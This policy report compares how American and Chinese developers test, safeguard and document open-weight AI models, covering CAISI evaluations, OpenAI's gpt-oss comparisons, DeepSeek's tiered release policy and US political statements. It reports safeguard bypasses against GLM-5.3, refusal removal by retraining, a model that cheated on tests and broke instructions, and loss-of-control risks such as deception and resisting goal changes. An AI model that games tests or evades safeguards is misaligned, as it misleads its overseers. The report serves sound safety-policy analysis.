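A company choosing between a downloaded Chinese model and a filtered American service can reasonably compare the two, but that comparison is a poor way to judge how well each developer trained its model. DeepSeek's own filter reduced R1's unsafe answers under jailbreak by almost as much as the difference CAISI found between R1-0528 and the American models, so filters could explain much of the gap between Chinese open models and American hosted ones. OpenAI's high scores for gpt-oss suggest that filters don't explain all of it, but OpenAI ran those tests itself, on different questions.

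### Does it matter that the tester is the US government?

CAISI is an interested party. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has since become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure that the United States dominates international standards. All the individual models whose assessments NIST has listed since mid-2025 are Chinese.

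However, CAISI has also published results that don't suit this purpose. It found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack.

Because the weights are public, other people can check the models. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own systems. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong technical ability across several kinds of hacking task, with the best results on short, well-defined ones. Irregular also tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions.

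GLM-5.3 is the best example of testers with different interests agreeing. Its developer, Z.ai, warned in August 2026 that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI assessed the model in September. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

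It is more contested whether Z.ai's two weeks of work achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

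However, outsiders can repeat only part of CAISI's testing. ExploitBench and the capture-the-flag set are public, so another laboratory can repeat the capability tests on GLM-5.2 fairly closely. The hijacking test and the sets of malicious cyber and biology questions are private, so the laboratory has to write its own questions to test safeguards. It also can't easily get the versions of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 that CAISI ran with their filters turned off.

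Repeating CAISI's tests on Chinese models also can't correct for its choice of what to test. gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra are as easy to download as GLM-5.2, so a tester with no stake in either country's companies could run all four on the same questions, with their refusals intact and with them removed.

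## How do developers on each side use the other's models to justify a release?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it compared the larger of the two models with three Chinese open models and cited the result among its reasons for releasing them. In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that classifies each new model by comparing it with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, most of which are American. Both companies use rival models as a capability baseline, and neither company's decision depends on how much those rivals have disclosed.

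### The Chinese models in OpenAI's decision

Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI gave more weight to "differential harm", or marginal risk, for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after releasing weights. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. Their developers' reports contained no dangerous-capability evaluations, so OpenAI ran the biology tests on these models itself. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted product apparently built on R1, to estimate how much an open model gains from web access. OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially improves biology scores.

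The closed baseline was a version of OpenAI's o3 that doesn't refuse requests. It represented the help an attacker could get from a hosted model by getting around its refusals, for example by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Using o3 also helped OpenAI judge the absolute risk of gpt-oss. OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below its "High" level, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better was probably below High too. By then OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so doing worse than ChatGPT Agent would not have shown that gpt-oss was below High.

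OpenAI then trained gpt-oss-120b further to remove its refusals and make it better at biology. The table compares this modified version with the Chinese models.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with the Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Written questions on the stages of a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three |
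| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | Clearly better than its competitors, as was the unmodified gpt-oss |
| SecureBio's four outside tests | About 3 to 5 points better on average than R1-0528 with web access |

The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in the comparison, though not by much. OpenAI also found that on most tests, at least one Chinese model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss without web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier, and wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release it. OpenAI also considers possible threats and available safeguards when it judges a model's risk.

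OpenAI modified its own model for the comparison but left its rivals' models as they were. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that this underestimates the worst the other open models could do. The error is on the cautious side, because it probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger addition to the danger than it was. But it also leaves open whether a modified Kimi K2 would have been better than o3. If so, the world was already in a worse position than OpenAI's results suggest, and defenders would have wanted to know.

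The result also depended on timing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished its analysis, so SecureBio compared gpt-oss only with R1-0528. In OpenAI's own tests, Kimi K2 was the model that matched gpt-oss on hands-on laboratory knowledge. If OpenAI had finished its work a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step beyond existing open models. When the baseline moves this quickly, a developer tends to benefit from waiting until someone else releases a comparable model.

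In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that even the most capable models it had released were well below High, and it compared gpt-oss with o3.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's paper was about what rival models can do. OpenAI, Google and Meta also accounted for rivals with weaker safeguards in their 2025 safety frameworks, though in quite different ways. Companies revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ.

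In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its own requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. It reasoned that its safeguards achieve less once the danger is available elsewhere. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a model, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

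OpenAI did not need this clause for gpt-oss because it judged the model to be below High even after modification. The clause would matter more for a hosted model that had reached High, if a Chinese open model had reached it too. Almost any hosted product with working filters would meet the requirement to stay more protective than a rival that had released its weights. Limits on the release would therefore have to come mostly from the other conditions, especially OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

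Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It set no conditions like OpenAI's, which gives it more room, since it could decide that too few others had followed and never say so.

Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework applied its most serious risk level to models that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios it listed. If a downloadable Chinese model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. Meta could thus reach a similar result to OpenAI's clause without accusing a competitor of anything.

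All three provisions depend on what rivals' models can do or how well rivals protect them. A rival that released dangerous weights without safeguards could trigger OpenAI's clause even if it published an excellent model card, while a rival with a weak model would not trigger it even if its card was almost empty. If OpenAI used the clause, it would have to publish more than usual, because it must announce the change and support its comparison with the rival.

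### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its internal policy on systemic risk on the evening of 3 December 2026. The next day, 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, although readers had saved copies. The article gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the summary or may have withdrawn it, so it's uncertain how far the company considers itself bound by it.

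DeepSeek wrote that it remains committed to open weights and doesn't regard openness itself as a risk. It argued that open weights speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves and allow users to keep their data on their own machines. It also recognised that it loses much of its control once people have the weights. The policy therefore requires separate approval for downloadable weights and hosted services.

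DeepSeek named four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, especially large-scale ones.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, meaning that a model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release or use such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation**, in which a model uses persuasion or deception to influence large numbers of people or the people who make major decisions.
- **Loss of control**, in which humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. 赵's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), a Beijing News report, lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the behaviours DeepSeek included.

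For each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the planned release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that DeepSeek separates ability from tendency because a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to is a different case from one that does. The distinction is less useful for open weights, because users can train a model's tendencies away.

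DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. It does this separately for each area and ignores overall rankings. This is sensible because a model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at hacking.

| Tier | Compared with existing models | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
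| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, risk reduction, testing without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and ethics-committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and ethics-committee approval |

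A red line is a level of danger that a developer treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek took its red lines from the second version of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote. According to 观察者网, the four areas contain five kinds of red line. Each combines the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that would enable the harm. In a red-line analysis, the developer assesses how close the new model comes to that combination, regardless of what other models can do.

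For L2 models, DeepSeek promised to favour safeguards that keep working after release. Considering a phased release would be a change, because developers had not reported one for any of the ten popular model families in *Open Technical Problems*.

DeepSeek will also test the model without its guardrails in all four areas. 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the policy, lists this test among the conditions for L2. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and several other reports describe it as a requirement for every model DeepSeek plans to release openly. The broader reading is more likely, because any downloadable model loses those guardrails.

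This test is weaker than OpenAI's tampering evaluation of gpt-oss because it leaves the model's refusal training in place. None of the accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention a tampering evaluation. DeepSeek had already tested R1 without its filter in 2025, so the main new parts of its promise are the four areas of risk and the link to a release decision.

gpt-oss would probably have been an L2 model in biology under DeepSeek's rule. Even the unmodified version beat the Chinese models on one test, and OpenAI's closed systems included ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High. OpenAI would then have needed a red-line analysis and a committee's approval, and its comparison with the High level and its Safety Advisory Group did roughly those jobs.

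### Who approves a release, and what happens if the risk is too high

DeepSeek set up an AI ethics committee to oversee the policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. The committee must approve the open release of any L2 or L3 model.

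The people who approve a risky release work for the company that wants to release it. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek partly addressed this by requiring its safety evaluation teams to be independent of its release management teams. That should make it harder for a product manager to pressure an evaluator. It does less at the committee level, where management and the product team have seats and outsiders attend only by invitation.

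DeepSeek's evaluators also have to write a risk estimate. According to 程, it covers how severe and how likely the harm would be, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the marginal and cumulative contributions of the release.

DeepSeek won't go ahead with a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that the company could pause, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. DeepSeek also promised to repeat its assessments during training, at deployment and with major updates, and to follow public reports about its models after release.

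观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models, to limit the risks of releasing the weights. This approach is close to the last of DeepSeek's three options.

### What DeepSeek promised to publish

DeepSeek said it would publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. According to 程, these documents would cover at least:

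- the model's name, version, release date and provider;
- its architecture, number of parameters, context length (how much text it can handle at once) and the types of input and output it supports;
- the channels through which DeepSeek distributes it, and the licence terms;
- its intended uses and known limitations;
- the data DeepSeek used in each stage of training, and how it handled personal information;
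- a statement that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, naming the areas of risk covered and summarising the results, including those of outside evaluations, with the main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision.

The last item would be the biggest change, since DeepSeek's main reports on V3.2 and V4 included no safety results. Under the new policy, a model like V4 would come with at least a summary of its results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a reason for releasing it.

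How much this improves on current practice depends on what DeepSeek accepts as a summary. Google summarised its safety tests of Gemma 4 as "minimal policy violations", and a DeepSeek card could summarise a cyberattack evaluation just as briefly. The policy doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing scores, the number of test questions or a comparison with human experts, all of which OpenAI included in its card for gpt-oss.

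DeepSeek will also keep the most important part of an L3 decision private, since it has to record the safety margin only internally. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek made no commitment to publish the full analysis. DeepSeek also set no fixed numerical limits and relies on expert judgement to decide whether a margin is large enough. ChinaTechNews suggests that organisations covered by laws such as the EU's AI Act may therefore still have to run their own tests before using the weights for high-risk purposes. METR had raised a similar complaint about OpenAI's unpublished thresholds.

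程 reports that the licence and acceptable-use terms are supposed to cover the dangers DeepSeek identified, but ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will keep using the MIT licence, which places essentially no limits on how people may use what they download. DeepSeek would have to put any restrictions in a separate document, and it's not obvious how it would enforce them against someone relying on the licence.

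### Six small steps to a danger line

Release rules that compare a new model with existing ones have a known weakness, which an example with invented scores illustrates. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a measure of how much a model helps someone attack computer networks, and experts agree that 80 would be dangerous. Every developer allows a new open model to beat the best existing one by no more than 5 points.

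An American developer releases a model that scores 55, which the rule allows. A Chinese developer compares its own model with that one and releases a model that scores 60. The two take turns, and each release becomes the baseline for the next. After *n* releases the best open model scores 50 + 5*n*, so the sixth reaches the line at 80. Neither developer has broken the rule, and each has added only 15 points. Steps of 2 points would only delay this until the fifteenth release.

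DeepSeek's rule differs because it has no fixed step and includes a comparison with closed models. Suppose the best closed model scores 70 at first and also improves by 5 points between open releases. The table shows the tier each model would get under this rule.

| Release | Best open model before it | New model | Best closed model | Tier | Points left before the danger line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
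| 1 | 50 | 55 | 70 | L2 | 25 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 | 75 | L2 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 65 | 80 | L2 | 15 |
| 4 | 65 | 70 | 85 | L2 | 10 |
| 5 | 70 | 75 | 90 | L2 | 5 |
| 6 | 75 | 80 | 95 | L2 | 0 |

The tier never changes, even though the last model is at the danger line, because each model is above the best open model and below the best closed one, and both keep improving. If the closed model had stayed at 70, the fourth release would have been L3 and faced the strictest condition. But DeepSeek can't count on American companies to stop improving their models.

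The red-line analysis can stop the series because the line stays fixed at 80. If DeepSeek requires a margin of 10 points, the fourth release just passes and the fifth fails, whatever other companies have done. With a margin of 3 points, the fifth would pass and the sixth would fail. The size of the margin therefore determines how far the series goes, and DeepSeek left it to expert judgement and internal records.

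An adequate margin has to cover more than measurement error, because people will keep improving a model after its release. A model that scores 75 in DeepSeek's tests might score 80 a year later, after others have modified it. If DeepSeek doesn't test modified versions, it needs a larger margin.

The policy's explicit ban on releasing weights without a safety margin applies to L3, and every model in the table is L2. An L2 model needs a red-line analysis, but the accounts of the policy don't specify a margin it has to show. DeepSeek could still refuse to release the sixth model, because the committee has to approve it and the company has said it won't proceed when the risk is unacceptable. The committee would have to make that judgement itself, since the L2 tier wouldn't require a refusal.

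The L1 tier leaves the larger gap. Suppose a developer with no red lines releases an open model that scores 90, and DeepSeek then finishes a model that scores 85, which is past the danger line. DeepSeek's model counts as L1 because it is weaker than the strongest open model, so it needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. The only remaining protections would be the ordinary evaluation and the general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk. A single reckless release in any country could therefore exempt every weaker DeepSeek model that followed from the company's strictest checks.

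DeepSeek could reply that its weaker model adds no risk, since attackers would use the stronger one. That is the usual argument for judging marginal risk, and it is partly persuasive. But DeepSeek's model might be cheaper to run, easier to adapt or much more widely used than the one that scores 90, and people who would never have found the stronger model might use DeepSeek's.

The cumulative contribution in DeepSeek's risk estimate could catch the problem. In the example, the sixth release has a marginal contribution of 5 points and a cumulative contribution of 30, if DeepSeek counts from the original score of 50. But the accounts of the policy don't give a starting point for the count or a total at which DeepSeek would stop. If DeepSeek restarted the count with each generation of models, the cumulative figure would be as small as the marginal one.

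A fixed baseline would solve this more directly. In the example, a rule that always measured from 50 would stop the second release at 60. OpenAI's April 2025 framework used a fixed baseline when it defined High capability in biology partly by how much help a model gives a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. If attackers can already download a model that scores 70, blocking one that scores 60 does little to stop them, and it deprives defenders of a model they could run on their own systems. DeepSeek's policy gives weight to these defensive uses. A moving baseline accounts for what is already available, but it needs a fixed red line for every tier to stop the total from growing without limit.

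### Why a capability baseline is not a disclosure standard

OpenAI tested R1-0528 itself, so its comparison would have come out the same way even if DeepSeek had published a thorough safety report on the model. DeepSeek will likewise have to test American closed models through their APIs, whatever their system cards contain. A company that borrowed a standard of disclosure would instead cite a document such as the V4 report, which has no safety results, to justify leaving out its own.

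Using a rival's model as a baseline is not evidence that a company has lowered its disclosure to the rival's level. Disclosure went up at both OpenAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI published biology comparisons for three Chinese models whose developers had published none, along with a long account of its own model. Under DeepSeek's policy, it would publish more than it did for V3.2 or V4.

Thin documentation makes baselines harder to use. OpenAI had the resources to run its own tests on DeepSeek's, Moonshot's and Alibaba's models, but a small developer may have to guess what its rivals' models can do. If it overestimates them, its own release looks safer than it is. Scores published by the rivals would make such mistakes easier to spot.

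A company can also rely on a baseline without publishing the comparison. If DeepSeek releases an L2 or L3 model and states in its model card only that the model kept an adequate margin, readers won't know which rival models DeepSeek compared it with, how far ahead it was or how close it came to the red line.

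## Do American officials and companies cite thin Chinese disclosure as a reason to ask for less?

American officials and companies often bring up Chinese models when they argue about AI rules, but none of the main statements from 2025 and 2026 cites thin Chinese safety documentation as a reason for Americans to publish or require less. The speakers treat Chinese models as a danger, as a reason to build American open models, or as a reason not to regulate. President Trump came closest to making the documentation argument in November 2026, but he was talking about regulation in general.

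To cite a documentation floor, a speaker has to argue that Americans may disclose less because Chinese developers disclose little. One way to test a statement is to ask whether its argument would still hold if DeepSeek and Moonshot started publishing thorough safety reports. An argument based on thin Chinese disclosure would no longer hold, while an argument that Chinese models are nearly as capable would be unaffected.

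| Date | Speaker | Wording or gist | Use made of Chinese competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | The global open-source standard should be "an American standard" | Reason to build American open models |
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House | R1 answered most questions about biological weapons | Warning about risk |
| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | The American lead "is not wide and is narrowing" | Reason not to restrict |
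| 16 April 2025 | House committee on the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China and censors answers | Warning about risk |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump administration, AI Action Plan | Open models have "geostrategic value" | Reason to support American open models |
| 30 September 2025 | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | Relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" | Warning about risk |
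| 24 July 2026 | Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others | "Premature restrictions" could "drive innovation overseas" | Reason not to restrict, without naming China |
| 13 September 2026 | President Trump | "Whoever wins AI wins" | Reason not to restrict |
| 24 September 2026 | Ion Stoica, Berkeley | Restricting American developers won't stop malicious people elsewhere | Reason not to restrict |
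| 8 November 2026 | President Trump | Rules must not leave America in "a deep second position" | Reason not to restrict |

The table covers only prominent statements. It leaves out most company submissions, congressional testimony and replies to the July 2026 letter. The White House received more than 10,000 comments while preparing the Action Plan, and a company or trade association may have made the floor argument in one of them.

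### What the AI Action Plan asks for

The government's main policy on open models is in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration wants to encourage open models because start-ups can adapt them without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data can keep it in-house, and academic researchers often need the weights for rigorous experiments. Its geostrategic argument is that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so America needs leading ones "founded on American values".

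The administration left the decision of whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". Its recommendations mostly concerned supply and demand, such as making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to buy and helping smaller businesses adopt open models. It didn't ask open-weight developers to publish safety tests, but it didn't justify this permissive policy by what Chinese developers publish. Elsewhere in the plan, it proposed that federally funded researchers disclose the non-sensitive datasets their AI models use, so it did not object to disclosure rules in general.

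For Chinese models, the plan gives CAISI several tasks:

- research whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor answers, and publish the results where appropriate;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy, including critical infrastructure;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, how widely foreign systems are used, and the state of international competition.

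CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, described the censorship task as clearly aimed at the increasingly popular Chinese models. None of the tasks includes checking what Chinese developers disclose about safety. The list also helps explain why CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking did not cover the model's safeguards.

The administration also wrote that the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have, so it told CAISI to work with developers to test models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. In this part of the plan, Chinese competition is a reason to test American models more.

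The plan's section on red tape argues for lighter rules on competitive grounds. To keep America's lead, the plan tells federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on AI-related funding, although it also says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. A state disclosure law could count as burdensome under this policy, regardless of what Chinese developers publish.

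### The warnings

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published Congress's best-known report on DeepSeek. The committee accused the company of sending Americans' data to China and shaping its answers to suit the Party, and said it had probably copied American models. It recommended tighter export controls, which would limit what Chinese companies can buy. Loosening disclosure rules for American companies would not have addressed any of these complaints.

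A month earlier, in its submission for the Action Plan, Anthropic had cited a weakness in R1 as a reason for more testing. It reported that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, and argued that the government needed to be able to test foreign and domestic models quickly.

In its submission a week later, OpenAI compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that Washington treats as a security threat, and argued that Beijing could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. It also asked for federal protection from the growing number of state AI laws, on the grounds that America's lead was shrinking. This argument for fewer state rules was based on Chinese capability and didn't depend on what DeepSeek had published.

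OpenAI's later request to California is better evidence of the standard it had in mind. In August 2025, while the state was considering a law on frontier AI, the company asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wanted fewer overlapping rules, but the European code calls for far more safety documentation from developers of the most advanced models than DeepSeek or Alibaba had published.

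Warnings about Chinese models can also be used to sell American ones. In September 2026, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* described a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones. Supporters of such a bill have a reason to want good American documentation, because a buyer who asks why the American model is safer will want to see test results. Lutnick's remark about foreign AI is also a weak argument for publishing less, because it gives buyers a reason to ask for proof.

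When Zuckerberg spoke of an American standard on an earnings call days after R1 shook the stock market, he meant the models and tools that developers around the world build on, not safety practice. A model can become a standard in that sense with an almost empty model card, as Qwen's popularity shows.

### President Trump's remarks in autumn 2026

Trump made the competitive argument repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). In Ireland the next day, Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details.

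In that exchange the president cited China as a reason not to slow down, while the heads of three leading American AI companies were asking for more caution. Their agreement with Amodei isn't evidence of how much they document, because company leaders can ask for a general slowdown and still publish little about their own models. But it is evidence against the idea that the whole industry was using China as an excuse that autumn.

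Trump's November remark comes closest to citing Chinese practice as a reason to ask less of American companies. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) dates the interview to 8 November, five days after the midterm elections. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was asked whether America should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He replied that the risks were manageable, that he didn't mind "guardrails", meaning safety rules in general, and that he was open to working with Democrats on them. But he didn't want regulation to leave America far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions.

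Trump's argument does rest on what China requires. Applied to documentation, it would mean that America can't require much because China requires little. But Trump was talking about restrictions that might slow American companies down, and he mentioned no model card, test or developer. He would presumably make the same argument even if DeepSeek published a hundred pages of results for every model.

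Trump's premise also misdescribes Chinese law, which requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. It would be fair to say that China doesn't require developers to publish their safety tests, and that its rules mostly cover the content a service generates. Trump didn't make that argument, which would have come much closer to treating Chinese practice as a floor.

On 19 November Trump went further in Shenzhen, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In the excerpts reporters circulated, he didn't identify any specific rule to drop. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with that of China's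 president, Xi Jinping, who spoke at the same meeting. Xi's call for cooperation on safety would have made it awkward for Trump to blame China's lax approach to it there.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has also discussed China mainly in terms of capability. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June 2026 he put America's lead at six to nine months. At the time, officials were debating how Anthropic should release two new models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just impressed Silicon Valley. An official could cite such a short lead to argue for haste or for caution, and neither argument would depend on Z.ai's documentation.

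### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The largest collective statement by American companies is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. More than 200 organisations signed it, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic. Some signatories are not American, such as France's Mistral, Japan's Sakana AI and the computer maker Lenovo, which was founded in Beijing.

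The signatories never mention China, but they do mention innovation moving "overseas", and the timing suggests they had Chinese models in mind. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 eight days earlier and was about to publish its weights. CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.2 the week before.

Most of the letter is about economics. Downloadable models let a start-up or university build on advanced AI without training its own, and let a business use a cheap specialised model for routine work. They also keep customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories want the government to fund computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

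They also accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition would be the wrong response, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They argue that closed models are not safe by default, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that open models let many researchers look for flaws.

The letter doesn't explain what counts as a premature restriction. A ban on releasing weights above some capability level clearly would. A requirement to publish a model card probably wouldn't, since it doesn't prevent downloads and the signatories praise transparency throughout. A requirement to run a tampering evaluation before release is less clear, because it could delay a launch by weeks and some signatories might call that a restriction.

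Critics could fairly complain that the letter includes no promise by its signatories to publish safety tests. Its safety case relies on outside researchers, who mostly start work after release. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but NTIA warned that for open weights this evidence may come too late.

The letter could encourage lawmakers to require less documentation, but its argument is about the benefits of openness and would work equally well if no Chinese lab existed. Signatories' own documentation practices also vary widely. OpenAI published a tampering evaluation for gpt-oss and Google gave no test figures for Gemma 4, yet both could sign the same letter.

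The signatories also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. They asked policymakers not to confuse this common technique with theft and to address unlawful copying through targeted legal measures. They were probably responding in part to American accusations that Chinese labs had distilled American models. If so, the part of the letter most clearly connected to China is a warning against letting anger at Chinese labs lead to rules that would hurt American ones.

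### If anyone can already download a comparable model

Stoica stated the argument that the letter only implies. He told Hall that he didn't see an alternative to the spread of capable models, and he questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. He has a stake in the question because he co-founded Databricks, which signed the letter. But his point about attackers elsewhere doesn't depend on his motives, and withholding an American model no better than GLM-5.2 could also push American customers towards the Chinese one.

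The argument's strength depends on how close open models are to the ones someone wants to restrict. Sacks's estimate of a six-to-nine-month gap implies that holding back the most advanced American systems still gains some time. Axios reports that leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that the world was only months away from AI that would dramatically accelerate cyberattacks. If that is right, a six-month delay could greatly help people fixing software flaws. The argument is strongest for American models that are no better than those Chinese labs have already released, as has been true of most American open-weight models.

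Some objections to restriction come from defenders. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive capabilities have much more trouble getting special access to closed models than researchers who work on defence. An unnamed security researcher told Axios that restricting American systems while Chinese ones improve could leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks.

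Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, partly answered Stoica's question about alternatives. He argued that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an AI agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Foerster similarly said that much of the danger comes from the software that turns a chatbot into an agent. Businesses can control that system even when they use downloaded weights, but attackers will set it up to suit the attack.

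These arguments don't support publishing less documentation. Unlike restricting a model, documenting it leaves it available and gives users more information about it. Even if a comparable Chinese model is already available, an American developer can release its own model and still publish what it tested. Stoica's argument strengthens the case for documentation, because when many models can be downloaded, users have to choose among them and secure them on their own.

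In the statements above, nobody makes what would be the best competitive argument against disclosure, which is that safety testing takes time. Retraining a model to see how dangerous it can become takes specialists and computing power, and outside review adds more delay. A company could lose customers to a Chinese rival that skips these steps while it waits for results. That worry is reasonable, particularly for small developers, but it is a better reason to use cheaper or faster tests than to withhold information about tests a company has already run.

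### What state law requires regardless of competitors

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report by the day of release, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions | Every developer above the computing threshold |
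| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Every developer above the computing threshold |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators in the transparency report | Those with revenue above $500 million |

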